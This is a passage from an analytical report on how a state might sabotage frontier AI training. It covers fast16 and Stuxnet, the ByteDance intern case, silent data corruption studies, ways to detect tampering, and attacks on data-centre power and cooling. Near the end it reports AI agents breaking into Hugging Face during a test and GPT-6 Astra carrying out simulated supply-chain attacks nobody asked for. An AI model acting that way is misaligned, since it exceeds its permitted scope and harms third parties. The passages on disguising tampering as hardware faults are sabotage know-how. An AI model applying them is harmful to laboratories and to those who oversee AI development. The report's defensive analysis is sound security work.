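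Nobody knows how much delay fast16 caused. Symantec thinks it would probably have delayed the building of a bomb, and Albright thinks it could have been "very disruptive" by wasting time and lowering morale. Neither has records from inside the programme, and neither estimates how long the delay was. It is also unclear whether the victims ever found the malware.

### Who wrote fast16, and who was the target?

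Analysts can tell from the code which programs and calculations fast16 altered and roughly when its developers built it, but they have to infer the target country from other evidence. Albright believes it was Iran because of the date, the access the developers needed and the focus on uranium. He also says academic publications show Iranians using both programs at the time. The Institute for Science and International Security (2024) had earlier reviewed many Iranian modelling studies that it thought likely to violate the 2015 nuclear agreement, but those studies were recent and provide little evidence of who was running which simulations in 2005.

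A further difficulty is that intelligence agencies disagreed about whether Iran was still doing weapons work. American agencies concluded in 2007 that it had stopped in 2003, while Israeli and German agencies believed it had resumed in 2005. Albright thinks a much smaller programme continued, with computer simulations but no physical tests, which would have made the simulations an attractive target.

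Zero Day reports that nuclear experts are certain that Iran was the target, but Albright told the publication that he could not rule out North Korea or possibly Syria. *Fast 16 Malware Aimed at Undermining Proliferant State Nuclear Weapons Programs*, Homeland Security Newswire's reprint of the opening of his institute's analysis, calls Iran "a credible target" in its headline, which seems a fair summary of the evidence.

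The best evidence of who wrote fast16 is the leaked NSA file. It listed software that NSA operators might find on a computer they had broken into, with notes on which items were friendly and when to pull back, so that they would not interfere with another state's operation. The entry for fast16 read "Nothing to see here – carry on". The NSA evidently knew about fast16 and did not want its staff to worry about it, which would make sense if the malware belonged to the agency or an ally. Zero Day names the United States, Israel or another ally as the likely creator, but the entry does not show which. When Fountain asked, the CIA and NSA declined to comment and the Israeli military did not reply, so the operation is still deniable after two decades.

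### The objections from Antiy

The Chinese security company Antiy replied to SentinelOne within days in *A “Psychological Warfare” to Show Off Cyber Capabilities*. Antiy praises the technical work and accepts that fast16 was a sabotage tool, but objects to the timeline and to the motive for publication.

SentinelOne wrote that fast16 came at least five years before Stuxnet. Antiy correctly replies that security companies exposed Stuxnet in 2010, but its makers had begun preparing it by 2005 and had used it by 2008. Zero Day also treats the two operations as contemporaries and suggests that both may have belonged to one campaign against Iran if the same states were behind them.

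The accusation about motive is harder to support. Antiy notes that SentinelOne published when talks in the Middle East had nearly collapsed and a new war against Iran seemed possible. It regards the publication as "psychological warfare", a show of American power meant to weaken Iran's will to resist. It adds that SentinelOne employs people with government connections and that the American government's share of the company's orders rose from 12% in 2021 to 37% in 2025.

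These facts would give SentinelOne a reason to please Washington, but Antiy offers no evidence that anyone in Washington asked for the publication or chose its date. Guerrero-Saade had been working on the file for years. Antiy also has interests of its own. It was already in a public quarrel with SentinelOne over how to describe American hacking, and it says openly that it has a political stance. It may be right about the publication's effect, whatever the intention, because Zero Day itself describes the revelations as a reminder to Iran that no part of its programme is safe from digital sabotage.

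Antiy's technical claims have held up less well. It wrote before Symantec's analysis and assumed that all three of SentinelOne's candidate programs were targets, so it warned of hidden weaknesses in bridges and dams. It also said the errors were often beyond the fifth or sixth significant digit, but Symantec found much larger errors, and only in simulated explosions. Albright doubts that the false results ever reached a real device.

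### Stuxnet: centrifuges that failed while the screens looked normal

Iran ran thousands of gas centrifuges at Natanz. These are fast-spinning tubes that separate the uranium used in reactors and bombs from the heavier kind that makes up most of the natural metal. The Stuxnet worm infected the industrial computers that controlled the centrifuges, raised the pressure inside them and changed their speed. Meanwhile, it sent the operators false readings that suggested the machines were working properly.

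According to Zero Day, Stuxnet's makers chose to do a little damage at a time, rather than try to wreck as many centrifuges as possible in one day, so that the engineers would struggle to find the cause and the United States would gain time to bring Iran back to negotiations. Stuxnet hid a real failure behind good readings, whereas fast16, if Albright is right about it, produced bad readings when there may have been no real failure.

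Stuxnet took about two years to prepare. Its makers registered internet addresses for controlling it in November 2005 and tested the sabotage in the United States early in 2006. After seeing the results, President George W. Bush authorised the operation. A Dutch mole then installed the malware at Natanz in the autumn of 2007. It stayed secret for nearly three years, until a version that copied itself more widely got beyond Natanz and crashed other computers. VirusBlokAda, a small security company in Belarus, found it in June 2010, and Iran acknowledged a cyberattack that November.

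It is much clearer who was behind Stuxnet than who was behind fast16. In June 2012 the New York Times published a detailed account, based on interviews with officials, that named the United States and Israel. Later reporting added the Dutch role. Neither the American nor the Israeli government has officially acknowledged the operation. A little under five years passed between the malware's installation and the Times account, and for most of that time no one outside the operation knew there was an attack.

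### The dispute over what Stuxnet achieved

Unlike fast16, Stuxnet had a target that outsiders visited. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, counted the centrifuges at Natanz every few months:

| Date of count | Centrifuges installed | Centrifuges enriching uranium |
|---|---|---|
| 31 May 2009 | 7,221 | 4,920 |
| 2 November 2009 | 8,692 | 3,936 |
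| 31 January 2010 | 8,610 | 3,772 |
| 28 August 2010 | 8,856 | 3,772 |
| 5 November 2010 | 8,426 | 4,816 |

The number of working centrifuges fell by 23% in eight months and was still slightly below its starting level after 17 months. By this measure, Iran lost well over a year in expanding the plant. Albright's institute estimated in December 2010 that Stuxnet might have destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges. The New York Times reported that internal Obama administration estimates put the delay to Iran's nuclear programme at 18 months to two years.

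The IAEA's figures imply that Natanz produced roughly 85 kilograms of low-enriched uranium a month in the middle of 2009 and more than 120 a month during most of 2010, even though fewer machines were running. Ivanka Barzashka (2013), in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?*, argues from this kind of evidence that any slowdown was small and temporary. She adds that discovering the attack made Iran more careful about protecting its plants, so it may have done the attackers more harm than good.

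Her evidence rules out a collapse in production, but it cannot show how much Iran would have produced without Stuxnet. As a rough estimate, if all the centrifuges performed equally well, Iran would have lost a little under three months of production by running 23% fewer of them for a year. Stuxnet may have caused only part of that loss, because Iran's centrifuges were unreliable. Kim Zetter's *Countdown to Zero Day* (2014) says that Iran normally replaced up to a tenth of them each year. With about 8,700 installed, that would be up to 870 a year without sabotage. This high rate of ordinary failure probably helped to hide the attack, and it also makes the damage impossible to measure precisely.

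In *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare*, Jon Lindsay (2013) argues that only powerful states could have managed the attack, because even this modest interference with a single plant took excellent intelligence and a great deal of engineering. He sees this as evidence against the belief, common at the time, that cyberattacks would let weak states hurt strong ones cheaply.

The counts also leave out what happened after the discovery. According to Zero Day, Iranian engineers lost confidence in their equipment and began to suspect sabotage whenever something went wrong. This may have slowed their work for years, but the better security that Barzashka describes made the next attack harder. Nobody has measured either effect, so a fair estimate of the delay is anywhere from almost nothing to about two years. A few months is a reasonable guess for lost production alone.

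### How far the comparison with AI holds

SentinelOne calls fast16 a forerunner of attacks on very expensive computing work of national importance, such as physics, cryptography and nuclear research. Frontier AI arguably belongs on that list. Like a simulated detonation, a training run is a long calculation whose right answer nobody knows in advance. If the model performs poorly, its developers will first suspect their own data and methods, much as weapons engineers would suspect their own design.

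AI developers have many more chances to notice a problem, though. At any point in the run, they can compare the loss with the results of earlier and smaller runs. They can also copy a checkpoint to computers outside the cluster and test it there. The engineers whom fast16 targeted probably had no comparable checks, because without physical tests they had no real results to compare with the false simulations. Even with its additional checks, an AI developer can find that a model is weak without learning why.

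Large AI developers are also now used to hardware silently corrupting data. But a check for one chip whose results differ from the others' would miss an error that every chip made in the same way. To catch an attack that copied fast16's method, the developer would need to compare the cluster's results with those from a system that does not share its software. Repeating a few training steps on a small, isolated machine would take very little compute compared with the whole run, but it would be hard to tell a small deliberate error from the slight rounding differences that are normal between machines.

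Time is a bigger obstacle for the attacker. Stuxnet's makers spent about two years preparing and did their damage over nearly three more, whereas a training run may last only three months. The target also changes faster. Natanz used the same type of centrifuge for years, and fast16 had to work with about ten versions of commercial software, but ByteDance's engineers rewrote parts of their code while runs were in progress. A tampering tool that worked in the first week might do nothing, or cause an obvious crash, in the fifth week. The attackers could stay in the cluster for several runs and try to slow the whole programme, which is closer to what happened at Natanz. However, each new run would give the developer another chance to find them.

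The victim's ability to seek outside help also matters. Iran bought much of its nuclear equipment in secret, and its engineers could not realistically ask the American supplier of LS-DYNA why their bomb simulations looked wrong. An American AI company can openly call the chip manufacturer, hire outside investigators, and buy or rent other machines. A Chinese developer under American export controls may be unable to replace suspect chips quickly, and if it acquired them illegally, it has good reason not to contact the manufacturer. The precedents are therefore a better guide to American sabotage of a Chinese laboratory than to the reverse.

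## Can an intruder degrade a training run from inside the cluster?

Someone inside a training cluster can stop jobs, destroy saved work or covertly degrade the training. In the few public cases, the accused was an employee with a valid login, and nobody has shown that a state was behind any of them. These cases are still the best evidence of how such damage looks to the people who have to repair it.

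### What each kind of damage requires

Stopping the job is the easiest way to disrupt a run. An intruder can do it with an account that can end other people's programs. Control of one machine in the run is usually enough too, because in most runs a single failed machine halts the rest. Neither method requires any knowledge of the model. But the recovery software soon restarts the run, so the intruder has to keep coming back, and each visit may leave another entry in the login records.

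To destroy checkpoints or code, an intruder needs permission to delete them from the shared storage and every backup, because a single recent copy would limit the loss. Keeping a copy on storage that nobody can erase from inside the cluster removes most of this danger.

An intruder who can delete checkpoints can usually read them too, and a checkpoint from late in a run may be worth almost as much as the finished weights. So a state would normally delete a checkpoint only if it couldn't exfiltrate it or had no use for it.

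To make training quietly worse, an intruder has to change the software, settings or data that the run uses, and keep the change in place while the engineers update their code. This takes detailed knowledge of the run. An intruder who doesn't understand how the code divides work among the machines will probably crash it. The intruder also needs to know what the loss should look like, to tell whether the tampering is doing any harm, and which checks the engineers run, to avoid them. Most of this information stays inside the company and some of it changes from week to week, so a foreign spy might need months to collect what a member of the team already knows.

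### The ByteDance case

The best-known accusation of this kind concerns Tian Keyu, a student at Peking University who spent three years as an intern at ByteDance. In October 2024, messages in WeChat groups claimed that an intern had sabotaged a large model, affecting more than 8,000 GPUs and costing tens of millions of dollars. Mo and Goh reported for Reuters that ByteDance confirmed it had dismissed an intern in August but called the rumoured losses "seriously exaggerated". Wu reported for the news site TechNode that, according to the company, the intern had worked in its commercial technology team and had not affected online services or other commercial projects.

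According to Marketing-Interactive's *ByteDance sues former intern for US$1.1m over code attack on model training*, ByteDance told staff in an internal notice that Tian had written and altered code to attack his team's research project in June and July 2024 because he was unhappy with how the team allocated resources. The company had first left the matter to his university. Insiders told the newspaper Southern Metropolis Daily that ByteDance sued because he kept denying everything and blamed another intern.

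The claim, which a Beijing court accepted in November 2024, was for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million), plus 20,000 yuan in expenses and a public apology. According to legal experts cited by TechNode, the sum matched the company's direct losses, including wasted computing power. If so, the losses were about 1.4% of the $78 million that RAND cites as the cost of training GPT-4.

The court has since found that Tian broke his contract and ordered him to pay 500,000 yuan, but it rejected both the 8 million yuan claim and the demand for an apology, according to 凤凰网科技's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026), an article by the technology desk of a Chinese news site. ByteDance appealed, and the appeal was still pending in mid-October 2026. According to IT之家's *挑战李飞飞*, which relays a Bloomberg interview, Tian lost his wages as well, while Tian says the 500,000 yuan equals his wages plus some of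 the company's legal costs. The court has not published its judgment, so its reasons for rejecting the larger claim are unknown.

Tian told his own version on a podcast in October 2026, just after news that his start-up had raised nearly $30 million. Several former colleagues answered with a long written statement. 字母榜's *田柯宇“投毒”疑云* (2026), an article by a Chinese technology publication, compares the accounts, which differ on almost everything:

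| | ByteDance | Tian | Former colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | About two months, June and July 2024 | About ten days, on roughly five occasions | March to the end of July 2024 |
| Motive | Unhappiness with the sharing of resources | Anger at an intern who stopped other people's jobs | Shortage of GPUs for his own project |
| Method | Writing and altering code | Stopping or freezing jobs with a program that GPT wrote for him | Stopping jobs, and altering training software so that the faults looked accidental |
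| Work affected | One team's research project | One intern's experiments | An image project and a larger video project |

The colleagues trace the first interference to March 2024, in an image project that used no more than 100 GPUs. The trouble stopped after the project's author downloaded a fresh copy of one component, but nobody found out what had caused it. From May the main target was Goku, a video generator project. At first its runs stopped every day or two. Later they could hardly last two or three hours, and then the loss jumped so often that the team could do no useful experiments. For the worst month or two, staff in Beijing, Shanghai and Seattle took turns watching the runs around the clock.

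Tian was in the chat group where his colleagues discussed the faults, and he attended the meetings. They say he used what he learned there to adapt his code to whatever they were about to check. On 30 July, one of them found altered software on a machine that only its owner and Tian had logged in to. Tian said he had just wanted to study the code, and the team did not pursue the matter further that day. The next day, another colleague found files in Tian's personal folder that appeared to be designed for sabotage, and the team compared them with the faults of the previous months.

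No court has tested this account. 凤凰网科技 found that two of the three people who vouched for it by name were joint first authors on Goku, so they were well placed to know what happened. They are not neutral, however, because the statement urges investors to check Tian's record before giving him money. Even so, Tian's figure of ten days is hard to reconcile with ByteDance's two months, and ByteDance gave its dates long before the quarrel over his start-up. Tian admits that what he did was wrong but denies blaming anyone else.

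But after finding a culprit, his colleagues may have blamed him for faults he didn't cause. Meta's OPT-175B run stopped about three times a day on 992 GPUs without any sabotage, and Goku probably had about a thousand GPUs or more, so some of its stops were very likely ordinary failures.

### What the cases suggest about insiders

If the colleagues' account is right, they noticed within days that something was wrong with Goku, took about two months to recognise sabotage, and needed about one more day to name a suspect. The earlier fault in the image project went unexplained for more than four months. Wu cites a report in the Chinese outlet Jiemian that ByteDance's automated machine learning team could not find the cause either. Despite having plenty of symptoms to examine, the engineers spent weeks looking for a technical explanation.

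A state would find the two months encouraging. It would be less encouraged by the one-day identification, but that speed depended on a suspect who had logged in under his own name and kept the files in his own folder. A trained agent would probably do neither. A remote intruder with a stolen password could leave login records that incriminate an innocent employee.

Goku is also the only real indication of how much time such an attack can waste. The project may have lost most of its useful work for a month or two, but it was one project in a large company, and ByteDance says its commercial work continued.

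*AI算法工程师做内鬼 17小时清空公司AI游戏89TB数据* (2026), a report by the Hong Kong news site 星岛头条, describes a cruder case in Beijing. An engineer surnamed Wang could still log in to a cluster with his old password after his department had to move off it in the summer of 2024. On 3 September he started deleting another department's files and went home. Staff noticed 17 hours later, by which time 89 terabytes were gone, including years of training material and the company's own models. All of that department's research stopped while staff tried to repair the damage. Prosecutors found that Wang had wanted the space to run an acquaintance's models. A court sentenced him to five years and ten months in prison, and a higher court upheld the sentence in 2026.

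If the deletion ran at a steady rate, it destroyed about five terabytes an hour, so an alarm in the first hour would have saved over 90% of the data. Cancelling an old account would have prevented the deletion altogether. A frontier laboratory should do better on both counts, but such basic lapses are common in fast-growing companies.

Both men had private motives, according to the people who accused them. That makes an employee useful cover for a state, because an engineer with a grievance or a sideline is a believable culprit, and investigators may look no further. Even with a suspect in custody, the link to a government can be hard to prove. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* reports that a jury convicted Linwei Ding of stealing Google's AI secrets for China's benefit. The OECD's *Ex-Google Engineer Convicted of Stealing AI Trade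 Secrets; Economic Espionage Charges Overturned* (2026) reports that a judge later overturned the seven espionage convictions for lack of evidence that he intended to benefit China, but left the theft convictions standing. Ding's case did not involve sabotage, and a government can act on weaker evidence than a criminal court, but a saboteur's link to a state would be at least as hard to prove.

### What accidental corruption does to a model

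Silent data corruption, in which a chip makes errors without warning, is the accident most like quiet sabotage. In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) paired each of 15 servers that had failed a cloud company's tests with a healthy one and trained identical models on both. Their software made every server run its operations in the same order. This meant healthy servers gave identical results, so any difference within a pair had to come from the faulty server.

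Errors build up over time, so the researchers ran three experiments to separate their effects. In the first, they replaced the faulty server's results with correct ones after each part of the model. In the second, they corrected the weights after each training step. In the third, they let the errors accumulate.

The error rate varied enormously between servers. On the worst, about 2.9% of the numbers coming out of one part of the model were wrong. On another, fewer than four in a billion were wrong, and three servers produced no errors in this experiment, though they had failed the company's tests. The errors came in bursts with long gaps between them. Some wrong numbers were more than a hundred times too large.

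Yet the gradient was never far off. The researchers measured the worst error on each server like this:

noise ratio = largest value, over all steps, of ‖faulty gradient − correct gradient‖ / ‖correct gradient‖

The double bars stand for the overall size of a gradient. The highest ratio was 5.1%, and half the servers stayed at 0.8% or below. In a large run the effect would be smaller still, because the cluster averages the gradients from many machines. If one server in a thousand had a 5% error and all the servers contributed equally, the average would be wrong by about 0.005%.

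As errors accumulated during pre-training, the weights on the faulty servers drifted away from those on the healthy server, but the loss stayed about the same, which suggests the models were similar in quality. In fine-tuning, which adapts a trained model to a narrower task, most of the faulty servers did about as well as the healthy one. On some, though, the loss jumped suddenly, and in some cases the errors ruined the weights completely.

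These results suggest that simply imitating a faulty chip would be a poor way to sabotage a run. Small errors on one machine may have almost no effect, and large ones tend to be easy to notice. For example, an infinite or undefined value on one machine will spread to the entire run when the cluster averages its results, and the engineers will see it at once.

Deliberate errors, however, could all push in the same direction. After 10,000 steps, they could add up to 10,000 times a single error unless training corrected them along the way, while random errors, which partly cancel, might add up to only about 100 times a single error. An intruder may also be able to alter software that every machine uses, which a defective chip can't do. Ma and colleagues show how well training tolerates accidents, but their results can't rule out serious harm from a well-informed intruder.

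Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TrainSDC*, deliberately introduced errors into different parts of the training calculation and compared the effects. When an error struck while the model was making its predictions, the damage depended heavily on its location. During the gradient calculation, location mattered less than the size of the numbers involved. An intruder who didn't know the victim's design would therefore have trouble predicting the result.

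### Why a deliberate fault can pass for an accident

Google estimates that silent corruption occurs once every week or two, or 6 to 13 times in a 90-day run. Suppose that a run has nine such accidents, and that a saboteur attacks one run in twenty, causing one extra fault. There would then be one deliberate fault for every 180 accidents. An engineer who always blamed the hardware would be right more than 99% of the time, so treating every fault as sabotage would waste time.

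Sabotage disguised as a hardware fault becomes less convincing if the fault keeps returning. A defective chip causes errors only on the machine where it is installed, so the errors stop when engineers replace that machine. If the errors continue after the replacement, or appear on machines that share only their software, the engineers have a reason to compare that software with a clean copy. An intruder who wants the sabotage to look like a defective chip therefore has to stay on one machine, and will lose access to it when the engineers remove it.

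An ordinary software bug also survives a change of hardware, so the Goku team could reasonably suspect their own code, data and settings before suspecting one another.

### How engineers trace a hidden fault

The loss is the number that engineers watch most closely. It jumps about from step to step, but averaging removes most of the noise. As a rough guide, if the fluctuations are independent:

steps needed ≈ (3 × normal fluctuation / size of the effect)²

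If the loss normally varies by 1% and tampering raises it by 0.1%, the rise becomes clear after about 900 steps. That takes five hours at 20 seconds a step, which is roughly the pace that Salpekar and colleagues' figures imply.

Tampering that starts midway through a run shows up as a change in the loss curve, but if it was there from the beginning, engineers can only judge what the loss should have been from their forecast based on smaller runs. If, for example, such a forecast can be wrong by 0.5%, tampering that raises the loss by less than that could pass for forecast error for the entire run.

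But a rise that small also costs little. Early studies of language models found that the loss falls roughly in proportion to compute raised to the power of −0.05. The extra compute needed to make up for a higher loss is then:

extra compute = (1 + rise in loss)²⁰ − 1

Offsetting a 0.5% rise in loss takes about 10% more compute, or roughly nine days of a 90-day run. Offsetting a 2% rise takes nearly 50% more, or over six weeks, but a rise that large should stand out because it is four times the assumed forecasting error. These figures are only a guide, since the scaling exponent comes from older and smaller models. Still, a developer with good forecasts can keep the hidden damage small even if it never finds the intruder.

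Engineers also record the size of the gradient, which can jump when a calculation goes wrong. In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) used such patterns to detect suspicious changes to the weights before they could do lasting harm. Their software repeated the latest training step whenever it detected one. This worked well on models with 60 million to 1.3 billion weights, which are far smaller than frontier models. The method is better suited to sudden errors than to a slight, steady bias, which it might never detect.

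A steady bias is easier to find by repeating part of the work elsewhere. If tampering affects a share *f* of the steps, and engineers repeat *k* steps chosen at random, then:

P(at least one bad step found) = 1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*

If one training step in a hundred is affected, repeating 300 steps gives a 95% chance of finding at least one affected step. A 90-day run at 20 seconds a step has about 390,000 steps, so the repeats would take less than 0.1% of the run's compute.

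An exact comparison like that of Ma and colleagues has no rounding differences that could mask small tampering, but it would miss a change to software that both servers share, which is the weakness fast16 exploited. A careful developer would therefore load the software for the exact comparison from a copy that nobody in the cluster can change, and would also run a rougher comparison with different software.

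Cloud companies already do something similar. In the tests that Ma and colleagues describe, a new server has to complete a small training run whose correct results the company knows in advance. The company repeats the tests when a customer returns the server. It can't run them while the server is in use, and some of the 15 faulty servers passed at first and developed faults during months of training.

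The last resort is to test what the model can do, but Anthropic's experience in 2025 suggests that such tests can miss a real decline. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three bugs that made the company's Claude models give worse answers. The first appeared on 5 August and sent some requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. It initially affected 0.8% of requests to one model, rising to 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. Anthropic began to introduce a fix on 4 September, 30 days after the bug appeared. Its own tests had not detected the decline that users were complaining about, and the other two bugs made diagnosis harder by producing different symptoms.

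Those bugs affected finished models in use and never damaged the weights. A model in training has no users to complain, which could make a fault harder to find. But training produces a loss at every step, and engineers can test the same checkpoint as often as they like. The 30 days show that able engineers can take a month to explain a fault even when nobody is trying to mislead them.

These checks slow training. Xia and colleagues protected two small models against silent corruption, which added 1.65% to 6.76% to the running time, or between one and a half and six days on a 90-day run. If sabotage would delay the developer by 45 days, the smallest slowdown is worth accepting when the chance of sabotage is above about 3%, and the largest when it is above about 14%. The checks also protect against accidents, so the version with the smallest slowdown is probably worth having anyway. A rival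 could still slow a laboratory slightly just by making it worried enough to add them.

The checks work best if few people know about them. Tian's former colleagues say he could follow the search for the fault from the inside. A laboratory that suspects tampering could have a small group run the comparisons on a separate system, but the investigation would then lack the engineers who know the run best.

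### Does AI make intrusion easier?

Intruders can break into AI firms' systems. In July 2026, during a security test, OpenAI's own AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and data for much of the industry, as OpenAI acknowledged in its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

Models are also getting better at the kind of attack that could reach a training cluster. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, with OpenAI's safeguards against hacking switched off. In 29.2% of simulated runs, the model carried out a supply-chain attack, tampering with software that the real target would later install. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 6.3% of runs, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). Nobody had asked the models to carry out these attacks,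 so the figures partly reflect their tendency to attack as well as their ability. A frontier laboratory should also be harder to attack than a simulation.

*AI hacking tool used in US aerospace sector intrusion, Google says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes threat intelligence on Chinese and North Korean groups that use AI to analyse stolen information, pose as recruiters and spread through networks. Posing as a recruiter is a way to approach a laboratory's employees. Analysing stolen information may matter more for sabotage, because the main obstacle to weakening a model quietly is not knowing the victim's methods. If an AI system can explain a stolen code base in a day, a saboteur has a better chance of acting before the code changes. A state with its own AI laboratory could then rehearse on a smaller model, though it still couldn't be sure how the full run would respond.

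Once an intruder is inside the cluster, AI makes less difference to their ability to stop jobs. Tian says he had GPT write his program in 2024, and the task was easy enough for a model of that time.

Defenders can use the same tools with better information. A developer has its complete code, every login record and the history of every fault, and it can use its newest model before anybody outside has it. An AI system could review each change to the training software before the change takes effect, and look for people or changes that repeatedly appear shortly before faults. Goku's engineers made this comparison by hand in a day, but only after they had found the suspicious files. An automatic comparison might have led them to the files weeks earlier. SentinelOne's partly AI-assisted work on fast16 suggests that such tools can also explain malware that people have failed to understand.

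There is less public evidence about defence than about attack, so these conclusions are tentative. AI probably makes a state more likely to get into a cluster and helps it learn its way around faster. It probably also helps a laboratory explain a tampered run sooner, at least if the laboratory closely monitors its own staff and software. Companies that let AI agents change training code create more accounts for an intruder to steal.

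### What a state could expect

A state that stopped jobs or deleted files in a frontier laboratory's main training run would probably delay it by days. The delay would reach weeks only if the laboratory had kept no protected copy of the files. The laboratory would notice quickly, and a deletion on that scale would look deliberate, so the state would have to rely on investigators failing to trace the attack back to it. They might well fail if the state used a stolen account or a disgruntled employee as cover.

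Quietly degrading a run gives the intruder better cover but a less certain result. A laboratory that can forecast its training loss accurately might lose a week or two without learning why. To do more harm, the intruder would have to cause damage that the loss doesn't reveal, or find a laboratory with poor forecasts. Either is possible, but an attacker could hardly rely on it.

Experimental projects are probably easier targets than the main run. They have no reliable forecast, their engineers expect trouble, and they are less protected. Goku was one such project and may have lost a month or two. The effect on the company's best model would be indirect, and there might be none if another team was working on the same idea.

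## Can power or cooling be disrupted without revealing who did it?

A training cluster needs uninterrupted electricity and turns almost all of it into heat, which the site has to remove continuously. An attacker could therefore stop a run by interfering with the grid, a generator or a cooling plant, without breaking into the cluster. The operators would notice almost at once, so the attacker would have to hide the cause of the failure or at least their own part in it.

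### Why a training site depends on power and cooling

Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates the size of AI data centres from satellite images, permits and company statements. Its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates that the computing hardware at Project Rainier, Amazon's site for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, can draw about 1,037 megawatts (MW), and the hardware at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, about 824 MW. By comparison, the city of San Diego uses about 800 MW on average. Both sites are growing fast. Clancy and Naugle (2026), in *AI Sovereignty*, used earlier Epoch estimates of 751 MW for Rainier and 295 MW for Abilene.

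Epoch AI expects about 80% of these estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so Rainier's real capacity could easily be from 740 to 1,450 MW. Cooling and other equipment add 20% to 50% to a site's demand, according to Epoch AI. A site may also divide its machines among several tasks, so these figures don't give the size of a single training run.

Clancy and Naugle treat electricity and water as levers that a state could use against a rival's AI. They note that racks (cabinets of servers) drawing more than 100 kilowatts need liquid cooling. As an illustration, suppose that 100 litres of water circulate through such a rack and that the plant chilling the water stops:

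warming rate = 100 kW / (100 kg × 4.2 kJ per kg per °C) ≈ 0.24 °C per second

The water would warm by about 14 °C a minute. Real sites would have more time because their pipes and tanks hold more water, but the servers in a fully loaded hall would still have to slow down or switch off well before anyone could repair a chiller.

Some sites also need a constant supply of fresh water. Clancy and Naugle's figures imply that Rainier would have used about 458,000 litres an hour at its earlier size. But they applied an average for AI sites, and a site that recirculates its water or cools with outside air could use far less.

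A training run needs steady power as well as plenty of it. The accelerators work in step, and Meta found while training Llama 3 that their combined power demand could jump or fall by tens of megawatts in an instant. Even a brief voltage dip can halt the whole run if it shuts down a few machines.

### What backup power covers

*Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* (2025), published by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the grid, describes how data centres usually keep running when grid power falters. Batteries or a spinning flywheel take over immediately and power the data centre for the short time until backup generators start.

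Some AI sites don't have backup power for their accelerators. Microsoft said in 2025 that a reliable grid connection had allowed it to leave out generators and batteries for the accelerators at a new AI site, where it expected power to be available 99.99% of the time. That would mean about 53 minutes a year without power, which a training run that restarts from checkpoints can tolerate. But the figure describes ordinary failures, and the supply may still be vulnerable to sabotage.

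Backup equipment also fails. Power problems remain the leading cause of serious data-centre outages, according to Uptime Institute's *Uptime Announces Annual Outage Analysis Report 2026* (2026), and most of these involve the batteries, switches and generators that should prevent them. For a site with full backup:

P(site loses power) = P(grid fails) × P(backup fails, once the grid has failed)

If the grid fails once a year and the backup fails one time in fifty, the site loses power about once every fifty years. An attacker who could also disable the backup would raise its chance of failure from one in fifty to near certainty. Backup power therefore protects a site much better against an attack on the grid alone than against an intruder who can reach both systems.

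On-site generation reduces a site's dependence on the grid but rarely eliminates it. Abilene's developer obtained a permit for about 360 MW of gas turbines, but the site could draw at least 990 MW at full load, including cooling, so the turbines could supply little more than a third of its demand. Other sites will probably rely more on the grid, including Stargate's site in Lordstown, Ohio, where Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* cites an existing substation.

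A site that generated all its own electricity would be safe from a regional blackout, but it would need a steady gas supply and working turbines. Without a grid connection as backup, a fault in its own plant could shut down the whole site.

### How long accidental failures last

At about 7 p.m. on 10 July 2024, a device that protects a high-voltage line from lightning failed, and the voltage nearby dipped several times in less than 90 seconds. NERC reports that the grid lost about 1,500 MW of demand, all of it from data centres. The data centres' own protective equipment, not the utility, had switched them to backup power. The grid's frequency returned to normal in about four minutes, but about 1,260 MW of demand stayed off the grid for hours, largely because some sites' controls required staff to reconnect them by hand.

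The grid operator PJM reports that this event and a much larger one on 22 July 2026 both occurred in the part of Virginia served by the utility Dominion. In the larger event, data centres disconnected about 3,800 MW of demand from the grid without warning after another line failure. PJM brought supply and demand back within limits in nine minutes.

Neither event blacked out the data centres. In Power Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, Shalin Savalia, an engineer who designs power systems for Amazon's data centres, writes that a facility keeps computing through a switch to backup power. An attacker who caused the same disturbance would probably not stop a site with working backup, but a site whose accelerators had none could lose its run. Others would see a regional problem with an innocent explanation.

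Disruption may become harder to disguise as an accident. US regulators have ordered NERC to propose, by the end of 2026, the first enforceable standards for how data centres behave on the grid, and PJM expects rules on staying connected through brief voltage dips in 2027. Savalia says compliance would involve installing fault recorders and sharing their data. Investigators could then check an operator's account of an accident against a better record.

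Cooling failures have done more damage to computing. On 27 November 2025, the cooling system failed at a data centre near Chicago that hosts the markets of CME Group, one of the world's largest derivatives exchanges. CyrusOne, which owns the data centre, warned its clients of a problem at 4:19 a.m. local time, according to a confidential report described in Bloomberg Government's *CME Data Center Woes Started 12 Hours Before Markets Opened* (2025). More than 16 hours later, at 8:41 p.m. local time, CME told its clients that trading had stopped (Doherty, Almeida and colleagues, 2025).

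Engineers restarted several chillers and brought in temporary cooling, according to Rigzone's *CME Futures Outage Disrupts Trading* (2025). Finance News Network's *CME resumes trading after data-center cooling failure halts global futures markets* reports that stock futures reopened at 8:30 the next morning, so the halt lasted just under 11 hours. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that CyrusOne had added backup cooling by that Sunday.

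About a week after the CME data center outage, CyrusOne said that staff and contractors had not followed the standard procedure for draining the cooling towers before freezing weather, and the system became overloaded (Energy Connects, *CME Data Center Outage Caused by Human Error, CyrusOne Says*, 2025). Such mistakes are common enough that a saboteur could plausibly blame one for the damage, but that explanation would have to hold up when investigators interviewed the staff and checked what each of them did.

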